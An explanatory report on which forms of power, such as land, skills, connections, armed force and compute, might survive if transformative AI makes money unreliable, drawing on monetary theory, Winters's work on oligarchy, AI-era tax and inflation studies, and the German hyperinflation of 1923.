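# Which Forms of Power Survive if Transformative AI Makes Money Unreliable

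## What money, holdings and power are

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, here mainly by doing most of the work people now do for pay. Some people who build or study AI expect money to lose much of its role in such an economy. Other things people hold would then matter more: land, skills, personal connections, armed followers, and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity on which AI runs). Which of these would still give their owners power is an open question. No economy has gone through this change yet, so most of the evidence comes from currency collapses and revolutions, where money or the state behind it failed for other reasons.

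Five people with different holdings fare differently on the day a currency fails. A retired saver's bank deposit could have bought several houses that morning, but by evening it buys groceries. A farmer has forty hectares of wheat and a mortgage. The wheat feeds as many people as it did yesterday, and the mortgage has lost value along with the saver's deposit. A surgeon still knows how to take out an appendix, and patients find something to pay with. An official's cousin gets a fuel permit by asking for it. The commander of the local garrison can take the wheat by force. The saver may have been the richest of the five and is now the weakest. The other four are harder to rank. The commander's men have to eat and might stop obeying, the farmer can't move the field, the surgeon can leave the country, and the cousin has influence only while the official keeps the job.

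### Money as a claim on other people

Economists usually define money by what it does. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), a Bank of England introduction, lists three functions. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept because they plan to pass it on. It is a store of value, which people expect to be worth roughly as much later as it is now. It is also a unit of account, which shops use to state prices and lenders use to write contracts.

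The functions of money depend on each other. Few people want payment in something that will buy less tomorrow, so a currency that stores value badly soon becomes a bad means of payment. This is why some Germans turned to foreign currencies during the inflation after the First World War. But something can serve one function without serving the others. Houses store value well, but people don't use them for everyday purchases. In some prisoner-of-war camps of the Second World War, even non-smokers took cigarettes as payment.

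Modern money is an IOU rather than a useful commodity. McLeay and colleagues report that bank deposits made up 97% of the money held by the British public at the end of 2013, with notes and coin making up the rest. A large saver therefore relies on the bank to pay out and on the currency to keep its buying power. Every such claim is also somebody else's debt, so if everyone in an economy pooled all their assets and debts, the financial ones would cancel and only things like land, houses, machinery and gold would remain. A currency collapse therefore moves wealth from people with claims to people with debts without directly destroying any field or factory, though it may later damage production.

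King (2004), in *The institutions of monetary policy*, a lecture by the then governor of the Bank of England, describes two opposing influences on whether people honour the claim that money represents. People use a money more willingly the more other people use it, which makes an established currency hard to dislodge. But they also have to guess how their government will use its power to issue more, and no government can bind its successors. King's example is Brazil, whose central bank doubled interest rates from 20% to 40% in September 1998 to defend the exchange rate. Investors became more convinced that the defence would fail, because they doubted that voters would put up with such rates for long.

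Money is unreliable, as the term is used here, when its holder can no longer count on it to buy what matters. The familiar cause is runaway prices, but a government can also cancel balances, or the issuer can collapse. The least dramatic cause is the allotment of important goods by other means, such as ration cards, queues or permits. Prices may then stay steady, and money may still work as a unit of account, even though people can no longer use it to buy what they most want.

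### What each kind of holding depends on

A holding is anything a person or group has that gives it influence over others or over resources, whether or not the owner can sell it. Holdings fail for different reasons, so it helps to sort them by what has to go right for each to work:

- A nominal claim is a right to a fixed sum of money, such as a deposit, a bond or a pension. It works while the issuer pays and the money buys something.
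- A real asset is useful or wanted in itself. It works through possession, as when a farmer lives on the field, or through a registry, as when an investor abroad owns the same field on paper. Compute is a real asset too, though a chip without electricity is close to useless.
- Human capital means skills, knowledge and habits. It works through its owner's own body and mind, so nobody can confiscate it as they would a house. They can still imprison the owner, or stop wanting the skill.
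- A personal network works through other people's loyalty, and through their still having something to give.
- Coercive capacity is the ability to make others comply by force or a credible threat of it. It works through organised obedience. A commander with three hundred rifles and no one willing to carry them has three hundred rifles.

For much of history, these categories overlapped. Claassen's *Property and Political Power* draws on the historian Rafe Blaufarb to describe France before 1789, where a lord's land often came with loyalty oaths, dues and legal jurisdiction over the people living on it. The crown also sold posts in the courts, the bureaucracy and the army, which buyers resold, gave as dowries or borrowed against. The revolutionaries of August 1789 set out to separate private property from public power, and modern law mostly rests on the assumption that they succeeded. If a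 state breaks down, the two may merge again, and a farmer's field and a commander's garrison could become a single holding.

### Property as something that needs defending

Real assets, which look like the most solid of the five kinds, are less solid than they appear. Claassen defines property as a right against other people with respect to a thing. The owner of a well can drink from it and can also keep the neighbours away. Being able to keep them away gives the owner power over them, but this power lasts only as long as they stay away.

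Winters (2011), a political scientist at Northwestern University, built the book *Oligarchy* on this dependence. It argues that all property claims rest on coercion and that societies differ in who supplies it. Winters says the very rich share one political aim, wealth defence, which means keeping their fortunes from the poor, the state and each other. In an interview with Ocampo in *Billionaire Wealth Concentration Is Even Worse than You Imagine*, Winters describes a power resource, such as wealth or political office, as something that empowers its holder without determining how the holder will use it. FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), a later interview, contrasts wealth with the admiration of millions that empowered Gandhi and with a warlord's control of a region. In it, Winters calls money and finance the most versatile form of wealth. That versatility is a large part of what the rich lose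 when a currency fails, because they lose both purchasing power and the easiest way to turn wealth into votes, lawyers or guards.

For most of history the rich defended their own property. *Oligarchy and Democracy* (Winters, The American Interest, 2011) describes owners who armed themselves or jointly ruled over forces they paid for, and who had to spend more on castles and militias as they grew richer. Under the modern state, owners disarmed and submitted to the law, and in exchange the state turned their claims into rights that it would enforce. *Civil Oligarchies* (Winters, 2011) calls this the most important transformation in the history of oligarchy and says that it took centuries. The change is also reversible, and *Oligarchy and Democracy* notes that wealthy people re-arm or hire militias again when states fail to protect property.

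The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* (2020) describes the four types of oligarchy that Winters distinguishes. In a warring oligarchy, each rich man fights to defend his own wealth. In a ruling oligarchy, the rich pool their forces and agree not to use them against each other. In a sultanistic oligarchy, a single ruler monopolises force and the other rich depend on him, as under Suharto in Indonesia. In a civil oligarchy, such as the United States, an impersonal state defends the wealth of the rich. In all four, the rich need something besides wealth to protect their fortunes, whether soldiers, standing among their peers, a ruler's favour or a working court.

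Rich people in a civil oligarchy don't need their own soldiers because the state defends their property. If the state stops, they have to hire defenders, and if the currency has also failed, they have to pay them in food, fuel, gold or a share of the estate. Defenders who can hold the estate by themselves may start to question whether they need the owner.

*Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review in La Vie des idées, objects that Winters assumes without proof that warlords and dictators were mainly motivated by defending their wealth, when many of them may have wanted riches in order to stay in power. The review also points out that the richest citizens of Athens, one of the cases in the book, paid heavily for the city's armed forces. These are fair objections to a theory of what rich people want, but they weaken much less the narrower claim that property gives power only while someone defends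 it, which holds whatever the owner's motives are.

### Failure of the currency and failure of the regime

Monetary collapse is the loss of most of a currency's purchasing power, often while the state survives. Regime collapse is the fall of the political order that recorded and enforced property rights. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to picture them together.

| | Political order stands | Political order falls |
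|---|---|---|
| **Money still works** | Britain in 2013: deposits, land titles and pensions all hold | Somalia after 1991: banknotes still buy things, but no national government enforces titles |
| **Money collapses** | Germany in 1923: savings vanish, while courts and land registers carry on | China in the late 1940s: hyperinflation, then revolution |

Luther and White, in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, show that Somali shillings kept circulating after the state collapsed in 1991. Economists commonly explain the value of unbacked paper money by the state's power to demand it in taxes or to force creditors to accept it, but Somalia no longer had a state to do either. Luther and White attribute the shilling's survival to inertia, meaning that people accepted the notes because people had always accepted them. This is King's network effect operating without a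 government.

The shilling survived but lost most of its value. With no authority to limit the supply, Somalis found it profitable to order forgeries from foreign printers. *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia* (Luther, 2015) reports that the largest note fell from 30 US cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, a loss of about 13% a year. The notes' purchasing power eventually settled at roughly the cost of producing another one, at which point forging was no longer profitable. Judged over those seventeen years, Somalia could arguably move down a row in the table, but it still shows that cash can outlive the government that issued it. A bank deposit is less durable because it also needs a bank that is still open.

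Currency collapse and regime collapse threaten different holdings. When only the currency fails, nominal claims lose their value, but a land title is as good as before. When only the regime fails, cash may still buy bread, but land titles and connections to officials lose most of their value. An AI-driven transition might not fit neatly into any of the four combinations of currency and regime outcomes. Access to the most capable AI systems could depend on something other than price even if the currency were stable and the government secure.

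### What it means for a holding to survive

In this report, a holding survives if, after a stated time, it still gives the same holder at least a stated share of the influence it gave before. Land nearly always outlasts a revolution, for example, but the landlord may lose it, in which case the holding has not survived. Applying the definition requires specifying the holder, the length of time and the share of influence, and quite a few arguments about what "survived" an upheaval are really disagreements about these three choices.

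Whether power survives depends partly on who counts as the same holder. A revolution may kill a landowner whose children become engineers in another city. The landowner has lost everything, but the family has kept its place through a different holding. A class can also outlast most of its members if newcomers buy the estates and live as the old owners did. Conversely, the Chinese revolution abolished the landlords as a class, but some of their grandchildren did well.

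Whether a holding is strong or weak can also depend on the time span. Farmland is a strong holding during a winter food shortage, but a weak one five years later if a land reform comes in between. Professional training can be a liability under a new government and an advantage two generations later.

Changes in wealth can be measured in absolute terms, relative to other people, or by rank, and the results can differ widely. The American Interest essay reports that between about 1920 and 1955 the average real income of working-class Americans doubled, while the real incomes of the richest 0.1% fell by 20%. That 20% absolute loss was a loss of about 60% relative to the average worker, since 0.8 divided by 2 is 0.4. It was no loss in rank, because the top 0.1% is always the top 0.1%. The relative measures usually matter more for questions about power, but absolute wealth matters too. Claassen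 argues that only "discretionary property", which is whatever a person owns beyond an ordinary standard of living, can buy political influence. A farmer who survives a collapse with just enough to eat would therefore have very little power.

Even with all three settled, the historical record is systematically misleading, because the people who came through an upheaval write the memoirs and turn up in later surveys, and the others mostly don't. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. Suppose 100 armed commanders and 100 surgeons each start with holdings worth 1 unit, and those who drop out of the record were left with nothing.

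| | Still there afterwards | Worth of each survivor's holding | Average over all 100 who started |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commanders** | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| **Surgeons** | 80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Among everyone who started, surgeons did better than commanders, and the typical commander ended with nothing. But the commanders who survived were more than six times as well off as the surviving surgeons, so a historian who looks only at survivors would wrongly conclude that force was the best thing to hold.

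The bias can also run the other way. If the 20 missing surgeons had emigrated and built up practices worth 1.5 units each, the average for all 100 would be 1.02, and the surgeons as a group would have lost nothing. Researchers can avoid this bias by starting with a list made before the upheaval, such as a tax roll, a land register or a medical school's graduating class, and tracing every name on it, including people who died or left.

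## Whether advanced AI would make money unreliable

OpenAI has warned investors in OpenAI Global, LLC that they might find it difficult to foresee "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the same notice, OpenAI called the investment high-risk, said investors could lose all of it, and suggested they think of it as something like a donation.

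OpenAI's warning to investors is weak evidence that AI will make money unreliable. Companies list every risk they can think of in investment documents so that disappointed investors can't complain later, and OpenAI wrote only that money's role was hard to know. The warning is still unusual, because issuers normally warn that an investment may pay nothing, while OpenAI also raised the possibility that a payout would matter less than investors expect.

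### What Musk and Altman expect

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has gone much further. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, reported in June that Musk thought money "will stop being relevant". In July he gave The Economist a date of 2036. He argued that people want money for the goods and services it buys, so they will have no use for it once robots and AI supply more than anyone could consume. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, recalls an earlier podcast in which Musk described wages as a database for allocating labour, which nobody would need if machines did the labour.

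Musk returned to the subject in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in early August and released on 20 October. According to Kommersant's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026), he doubted that money would keep any value over a few generations and again advised against saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away. A day later, Lenta.ru's *С Маском не согласились по поводу потери деньгами значимости* (2026) summarised his view that power, kilowatts, mass and energy would replace money.

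These claims are hard to reconcile. If everyone can have whatever they want, there seems little reason to count kilowatts. Kilowatts and tonnes of material would matter only if they were scarce, and then something would have to decide who gets them. Musk could reply that human wants are limited but machines' demand for energy and materials is not. That position is coherent, but scarcity would remain in such an economy, because machines would compete for whatever was left after people had plenty.

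Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, challenged Musk to pledge his whole fortune, then about $1 trillion, to charity by 2036 if money won't matter that year. Musk replied that he was about to do something similar. Kommersant reports that he also told Isaacson he keeps his large blocks of SpaceX and Tesla shares for corporate control and votes, not to accumulate wealth. If his forecast came true, he would therefore lose less than a retired saver with a bank deposit, because votes in a rocket company could still be valuable when dollars no longer mattered.

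Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees with Musk. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think money will still matter in ten years." Lenta.ru presented the same remark in October as a reply to Musk, but it was probably repeating an old one, since the IBTimes UK article appeared on 4 August. According to GMX's *Sam Altman: AI can't solve economic inequality*, he also told the news site TMZ that he expected AI to make many things much cheaper. But he named the concentration of power and wealth among his greatest concerns and saw many reasons to think AI "won't just magically solve wealth inequality".

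The investor Vinod Khosla took a position between the two, writing that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". On this view, the outcome depends less on what machines can produce than on what governments and owners do with it. Their choices could make money unreliable in four ways.

### New money in place of wages

Asked how people without jobs would live, Musk said the Treasury should send them cheques. His interviewer objected that printing money on that scale causes inflation. According to Kanchwala, in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, Musk answered that inflation is the ratio of money to goods and services, so a government could safely create money if output rose enough, and he predicted that deflation would be the problem.

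His answer is a version of the quantity equation, MV = PY. M is the amount of money, V (velocity) is how many times a year the average unit of money buys something newly produced, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of output. The left side is what buyers spend and the right side is what sellers receive, so the two are equal by definition. Dividing both sides by Y gives P = MV/Y, so if V stays constant, prices follow the ratio of money to output, as Musk said.

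Suppose an economy produces output worth 100 a year, pays wages of 48 and has a money stock of 80, so that V is 1.25. Machines take over half the paid work, and the government replaces the lost 24 with newly issued money. The money stock grows by 24/80, or 30%. What happens to prices depends on how much more the machines produce:

| Growth of money | Growth of output | New price level (old = 1) | Change in prices |
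|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.30 / 1.05 = 1.238 | up 23.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.30 / 1.30 = 1.000 | none |
| 30% | 60% | 1.30 / 1.60 = 0.813 | down 18.8% |

Musk is right about the last row, where the government has handed out a great deal of new money and each unit buys 23% more than before. But money has become better to hold in that case, so the row does not support the idea that savings will be useless.

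Prices in the top row rise quickly, though not yet catastrophically. At 23.8% a year, they would be about eight and a half times as high after a decade, and a deposit that paid no interest would have lost 88% of its purchasing power. This turns into a collapse only if V rises. In the second year, with V constant, people hold money worth 84 at the original prices, and issuing cheques with the same purchasing power requires money growth of 24/84, or 29%. If people spend their money faster because it is losing value, and V rises by a fifth, they hold only 70, and the same cheques require growth of 34%. If V doubles, they require 57%. Faster money growth gives people more reason to get rid of their money, which forces the government to issue it faster still.

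V can also fall. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, model an economy in which automation raises productivity but cuts workers' share of income. Workers spend a large part of what they earn, so total demand may drop and cause a slump. In the top row of the table, a 19% fall in V would cancel the price rise, and the cheques would only have replaced lost spending. Fornaro and Wolf find that loose monetary policy can turn such a slump into a boom. But the central bank faces a worse trade-off between inflation and jobs in the meantime, and it may be unable to loosen policy enough because it can't cut interest rates far below zero.

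So cheques from the Treasury don't make money unreliable by themselves, but they do if the government issues money faster than output grows and keeps doing so after people notice. Timing makes this more likely, because workers need the cheques as soon as they lose their jobs, while the power stations and factories needed for extra output may take years to build. A government could instead collect the 24 in tax from the machines' owners and send the same cheques without adding to M. Quartz reports that Altman would rather give people an ownership share in what AI creates than a simple dividend.

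### A shrinking tax on wages

Taxing the owners is easy to propose, but modern states collect much of their revenue from workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, examine what happens to that revenue when machines can do essentially all valuable work. They use a standard production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners. Workers receive the remaining 1 − α, so a wage tax at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. With a 30% tax, this is 18% of output at a capital share of 40%, 3% at a share of 90%, and 0.3% at a share of 99%. Raising the rate can't make up for the fall, because even a 100% tax would collect no more than 1 − α of output, and people would stop working well before the rate got that high. Korinek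 and Lockwood show that the maximum revenue, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one.

However, a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth just as much. If the economy had grown sixfold by the time the capital share reached 90%, the 3% would be worth as much as the original 18%. The state could still pay for everything it used to pay for, but it would struggle with the new obligation to support people who no longer earn and to keep them from falling far behind the owners of capital.

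Korinek and Lockwood argue that a consumption tax could largely replace the wage tax as long as people remain the main consumers, because it falls on all purchasing power, including wealth built up before the tax began. States could collect it on AI services through existing sales taxes, for instance as a charge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI firms bill their customers. They could also tax rents from things in fixed supply, such as land and radio spectrum, without discouraging production. Later, autonomous AI systems might absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then fail too, and the state would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

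A government that can levy these taxes has no need to print money. Korinek and Lockwood don't predict that governments will print it, and a shrinking wage tax would make a currency unreliable only if something else also failed. Governments might be unable to pass the new taxes, since a tax on AI capital would fall on the richest people and set off the wealth defence that Winters describes. Borrowing could also become more expensive. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund note on a December 2025 workshop, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) point out that investors who expect an AI boom may push up real interest rates before the growth arrives, which would hurt governments already deep in debt. They add that current rates give little sign that markets expect extremely rapid growth soon.

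The governments in most danger may be those of countries that use AI but don't own it. Participants in the IMF workshop expected rapid adoption to send capital towards places with favourable taxes, reliable energy and good access to data. A country without these advantages could lose wage taxes as machines replaced workers, and be unable to tax the machines' owners or data centres abroad. That would leave it with only weak alternatives to funding from its central bank. Its currency might then fail while the dollar held up well, so whether AI makes money unreliable could depend on the currency.

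### Scarce things that money can't buy

Rationing could make money unreliable even if prices stay steady. If the most capable AI systems and the electricity to run them are scarce, a government or laboratory could sell access to the highest bidder, or it could allocate access by other criteria, such as national security, a project's merits or loyalty. Under those criteria, being rich would not give an applicant priority.

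A high price can look like a refusal to sell. If a hospital can't afford an AI system for designing treatments but could get it with a large enough bid, money still works and the hospital just has too little of it. But the laboratory might not sell at any price, perhaps because it earns more by using the system for its own research or because the state has forbidden the sale. In that case, power has moved to whoever decides on access.

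Resale tends to undo rationing. When people can trade ration coupons, the rich buy them, and money again determines who gets the goods. An AI laboratory that rations access to its models has better means of preventing resale than a wartime ministry did, because it can tie access to a named user, monitor that user's activity, and revoke the access.

Evidence from the AI industry only partly supports this account. Barhoumi and colleagues report that frontier models require such large investments that market power concentrates in a few firms, which makes those firms gatekeepers. Participants in their workshop also discussed licensing the most advanced models. But the price of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99%, the opposite of what one would expect if their makers were turning customers away. Rationing is more likely for the most advanced models, which are the most useful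 to their makers and the most worrying to governments.

Consumer price statistics would not show the change, because they only record what people pay for things they can buy. A country could report low inflation for years while its wealthiest savers lost most of their influence.

### Machines that keep their own accounts

The last route begins with AI systems trading with each other. At first they would trade on behalf of human owners and settle in dollars. Later they might price things in computing time or energy, which are closer to their own needs, as in Musk's remark about kilowatts and mass. If this trade grew much faster than trade with people, human money would become a claim on a shrinking share of the economy.

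The second stage in Korinek and Lockwood's paper has some of these features. In that stage, AI systems produce most economic value and use more and more of it for purposes other than human consumption. But Korinek and Lockwood focus on how to tax such systems, and their argument doesn't require the systems to abandon the dollar.

A second unit of account wouldn't in itself hurt people who hold money in the first. Many countries use a foreign currency alongside their own, and people can exchange one for the other. An AI system that priced everything in computing time would probably still need dollars to pay for land, taxes and human suppliers, and as long as it did, people could exchange dollars for computing time. Dollars would fail only if AI systems no longer needed anything that people sell for dollars, or if they refused to sell people what they wanted.

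Even without such a refusal, people's money could come to buy a much smaller share of total output. Suppose sales to people stay at 100 while sales between machines grow from 10 to 900. Someone with 1% of all human money can still buy 1 unit of output and lives just as well, but their share of total output falls from about 0.9% to 0.1%. A household would barely notice the drop, but a billionaire used to shaping the economy would notice having less influence over it.

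### Why scarcity may keep money alive

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* argues the opposite, that abundance shifts scarcity elsewhere but never abolishes it. AI can make anything digital or easily copied very cheap, but it can't make more of central Tokyo. Proximity to infrastructure, culture and other people is also limited, as are a sought-after performer's evenings and the seats at a concert. Luxury brands and authenticated artworks are valuable because there are few of them, and an abundance of good copies might raise the price of the originals.

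The argument applies to more than luxuries. Electricity may be cheap on average and still run short at peak hours, when someone has to decide which users wait. Bandwidth and computing capacity can run short in the same way. Prices let people show how urgently they want something, and without them access depends on queues, quotas and officials' decisions. Complex systems also create new risks that people will want to insure against, and insurance policies and loans are hard to write without a unit of account.

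If machines made most goods and services very cheap, housing could still be scarce, and money would matter as much as ever because it would determine who lives where. For example, a household earns 100 a year and spends 70 on goods and services and 30 on rent. Machines then cut the cost of the goods and services by 90%, to 7. If the household's income holds up and it wants no more of them than before, it has 93 left for rent. Its neighbours also have 93, and the number of homes in the neighbourhood hasn't changed, so they could bid the rent up to 93. The household's old basket would then cost 100 again.

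This seriously weakens Musk's argument from abundance. Money may have been a database for allocating labour, but it also allocates land, energy and places in the queue, and robots don't remove the need to allocate those. The part about human time is less secure. A skilled surgeon's hours are valuable now because few people can do the work. If a machine did it better, those hours would lose much of their value, and their scarcity would matter only where patients insisted on a human. Korinek and Lockwood allow that demand for some human-made goods and services may last even when machines are extremely capable, but nobody knows how large it would be.

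The need to allocate scarce things doesn't guarantee that money will stay reliable. Prices are a good way to allocate them, but governments have often chosen worse ones. A general need for money also doesn't protect any particular currency, as Germans showed when they turned to foreign currencies after the First World War. People with savings in a currency that fails are still hurt, even if money survives as an institution.

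### What central bankers and the IMF foresee

Economists at official institutions have looked at AI mainly as a source of inflation and financial trouble. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026), written in a personal capacity at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, starts from a standard model in which inflation depends on firms' costs relative to their productivity and on the inflation they expect. AI could lower those costs if better forecasting and stock control make it cheaper for firms to expand, or raise them if competition for specialised chips and skilled staff makes expansion more expensive.

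In Lenzu's most worrying case, firms become less productive for a while as they reorganise around AI, which raises their costs and prices. Investors anticipating the eventual gains have already driven share prices up to fragile levels. A central bank might then set off a crash if it raised interest rates to fight inflation, but cutting them to calm the markets would worsen inflation. Lenzu calls this an AI-specific stagflation risk, and concludes that central banks need better tools for assessing the economy but no new objectives.

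Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, think in *AI and the global economy* that AI could first raise inflation, through investment and spending by people whose shares have risen, and later lower it as productivity improves. AI firms' share of American stock market value rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025. These firms are also borrowing more to build, and raised $243 billion in bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. If the expected profits don't arrive, falling share prices could tighten credit and weaken demand.

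A crash of that kind would hurt shareholders and lenders much more than people holding cash, whose money would buy more shares afterwards. It would threaten money itself only indirectly, if banks failed or a government issued money to rescue them.

The productivity gains in the estimates that Aldasoro and colleagues collect are also much smaller than the abundance Musk predicts. The median is an extra 0.5 percentage points a year, which would make output about 5% higher after ten years than otherwise. With gains of that size, 30% growth in the money supply would lead almost entirely to higher prices. But their bulletin covers near-term conditions, so it is a poor guide to an economy in which machines do most paid work.

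The IMF exercise comes closer to such an economy. About 50 participants assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and they compared slow adoption with a "runaway" scenario in which it spreads quickly. In the runaway scenario, many workers lose their jobs early and default on their debts, which puts pressure on banks that lend heavily to consumers. Even then, participants couldn't say whether prices would rise or fall, because machines would expand supply while unemployed people cut their spending. Barhoumi and colleagues write in their summary that central banks would face noisier signals about inflation and be less sure how their policies work.

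That is far from monetary failure. Economists often reserve "hyperinflation" for prices that rise by 50% a month, or about 130-fold in a year. Lenzu, the BIS staff and the IMF participants all describe economies in which people still accept the currency and a central bank still tries to manage it. But the IMF scenarios cover only five years and are based on what informed people thought likely in discussion, so they can't rule out a later collapse.

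### How much support each route has

The best-supported way money could become unreliable is that states or laboratories allot scarce things instead of selling them. This doesn't require a central bank to make a mistake or tax revenue to collapse, and governments have rationed goods many times. Even The Daily Economy, in its defence of money, says that queues, quotas and official discretion take over where prices don't operate. But evidence is lacking that states or laboratories would turn buyers away across a large part of the economy when they could charge more.

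The erosion of wage taxes ranks next. Korinek and Lockwood derive the fall in wage tax revenue mathematically, and participants in the IMF workshop expected it too. The next step, in which a state gives up on other taxes and finances itself with new money, rests on guesses about politics. New money in place of wages ranks a little lower because it begins with a policy that governments may never adopt and could reverse once prices started to rise. The two could easily merge, since a state short of tax revenue would also be tempted to pay for its cheques with new money. Separate accounts among AI systems have the least support, resting on a remark by Musk and a theoretical stage of development that is compatible with dollars.

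Musk's abundance scenario and a currency collapse have nearly opposite consequences for what is worth holding. In a collapse, people want bread as much as ever but can't buy it with banknotes, so a farmer with wheat is in a strong position. In a world of abundance, bread costs almost nothing, so wheat is worth no more than banknotes. Past currency collapses are therefore fairly good evidence about what happens when a government issues too much money, but much weaker evidence about a world in which machines have made most goods nearly free.

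## Who gained and who lost when currencies collapsed

A currency collapse moves wealth from savers to debtors. The amount depends on who owed what to whom when prices began rising fast, and what courts and governments do afterwards affects how much of it the debtors keep.

### One factory and one debt

Suppose a firm owns a factory worth 100 and owes a saver 60. The owners' equity is the difference, 40. Prices then rise a hundredfold. The factory is now worth 10,000, but the firm still owes 60. The owners' equity is now 9,940, which buys what 99.4 bought before. The saver's 60 buys what 0.6 bought before. At the old prices, the inflation has moved 59.4 from the saver to the owners.

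If prices halve instead, the factory is worth 50 but the firm still owes the saver 60, so it is insolvent. That 60 would now buy what 120 bought before, but the firm can't pay it. The saver therefore takes over the factory, which is worth 100 at the old prices, and the owners lose everything.

If a firm has assets A and debt D, and the price level is P (starting at 1), its equity at the original prices is A − D/P. The owners lose all their equity once P falls to D/A, which is 0.6 here.

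| At original prices | Owners | Saver |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 |
| Prices rise a hundredfold | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Prices fall by 18.8% | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| Prices halve | 0 | 100 |

In the earlier case, where machines raised output by 60% while the government expanded the money supply by 30%, prices fell by 18.8%. If Musk is right that AI will bring deflation, the winners and losers would be the reverse of those in a currency collapse. Savers with bank deposits would gain, at least while the banks' borrowers can pay. Indebted owners would lose, and so perhaps would the AI firms that are now borrowing heavily to build data centres.

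The example assumes that the factory's price moves with all other prices, but AI might change prices unevenly. A mortgaged flat in central Tokyo could become more expensive while most goods became cheaper, and its owner would have no trouble with the debt. A mortgaged factory could lose value much faster than average if machines elsewhere made the same product for a tenth of the cost.

### Seven hundred German firms

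The economist Irving Fisher described the deflationary version of this transfer in 1933. Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2024) tested the inflationary version on Germany after the First World War in *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation*. From the armistice in November 1918 to June 1922, German prices rose about thirtyfold while the economy boomed. Then, after the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, and disputes over war reparations, inflation passed 50% a month. The price of a dollar rose from 4.2 marks before the war to 4.2 trillion by November 1923, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Inflating Away the Debt* (2023), a summary by the same researchers.

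Most lenders didn't expect the mark to collapse. German prices had risen an average of only 0.7% a year between 1871 and the war, and firms could still sell long-term bonds at fixed interest in 1919 and 1920. In 1922 many borrowers repaid their loans early because they expected the mark to recover. John Maynard Keynes bet against the mark but lost £20,000, because other foreigners were buying marks and held the price up for longer than he had expected.

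Lenders could not renegotiate their contracts. Among the company bonds outstanding at the end of the war, the median bond dated from 1906 and ran until 1940, and none of the bonds Brunnermeier and colleagues examined promised payment in gold. Workers were in a better position because they could renegotiate their wages. Wages changed about every nine months when prices were stable, and at least monthly once annual inflation passed 200%. Real wages still fell until the end of 1920, most of all for skilled salaried staff.

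To measure how the inflation affected borrowers, the researchers digitised an investors' manual with the accounts of about 700 companies and added share prices from a Berlin financial newspaper. They tested whether firms with more debt in 1917 later did better than less indebted firms in the same industry. The average firm's liabilities in 1917 were 43% of its assets, and nobody could yet have borrowed in anticipation of the later defeat and inflation. Employment in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel from 1914 to 1918, which makes the comparison more credible.

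In every row of the table except the one on shares, "more indebted" means that a firm's ratio of liabilities to assets was 18 percentage points higher.

| Outcome | Firms in general | More indebted firms |
|---|---|---|
| Interest costs | Fell by about 10 percentage points as a share of expenses | Fell by about 2.5 points more |
| Bankruptcies | Fell as inflation rose, and stayed low even in 1923 | No separate estimate |
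| Equity in the accounts, adjusted for inflation | Up 119% from 1919 to 1924 | 33% larger increase |
| Share returns, adjusted for inflation | Negative | Most indebted fifth lost about 22% a year, least indebted fifth about 30% |
| Employment | Grew strongly until 1922 | 7.5% higher |

Unemployment reached nearly 30% in 1923. Firms normally fail in large numbers in such a slump, but these did not, because by 1922 inflation had already wiped out most of what they had owed in 1917. Once inflation passed about 500% a year, further increases barely reduced bankruptcies.

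If debt relief caused the extra hiring, the effect should be strongest among firms with long-term debt, since a short loan soon comes up for renewal at a higher rate. The same 18 points of extra liabilities went with 13.1% more employment among firms with the most long-term debt, and 6.6% more among firms with the least. The results also held after adjusting for exports, links to particular banks and board members' connections to the government. In the boom of 1926 to 1928, when there was no great inflation, indebted firms grew no faster than others.

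The evidence is weaker on how much the whole economy gained. Applied to all company debt, the estimates imply an 18% rise in employment, about as large as the actual rise. But some of the indebted firms' growth may have come at the expense of less indebted rivals, and the calculation leaves out the cuts in spending by ruined savers. It also uses only the 280 or so firms with employment figures and the other necessary data.

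### Owning a firm and owning its shares

The average firm's equity more than doubled in its accounts, but people who held its shares lost money every year on average. Brunnermeier and colleagues give several explanations from earlier research: investors expected heavy taxes on firms, were very uncertain, and may have mistaken rising prices in marks for real gains. Indebted firms' stock market advantage is the least robust of the results. It appears when the researchers re-sort firms by debt each year, but it is smaller and usually statistically insignificant when they use firms' 1917 debts.

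Dividends had also fallen almost to zero relative to share prices by 1923, because managers kept the windfall inside the business. This hardly mattered to someone who controlled an indebted firm, since the factory was still running and the debt was gone. But a small shareholder who needed money for groceries had to sell some shares at whatever price the market offered. How well shares protected their owner therefore depended on whether the owner controlled the firm and how long they could wait before selling.

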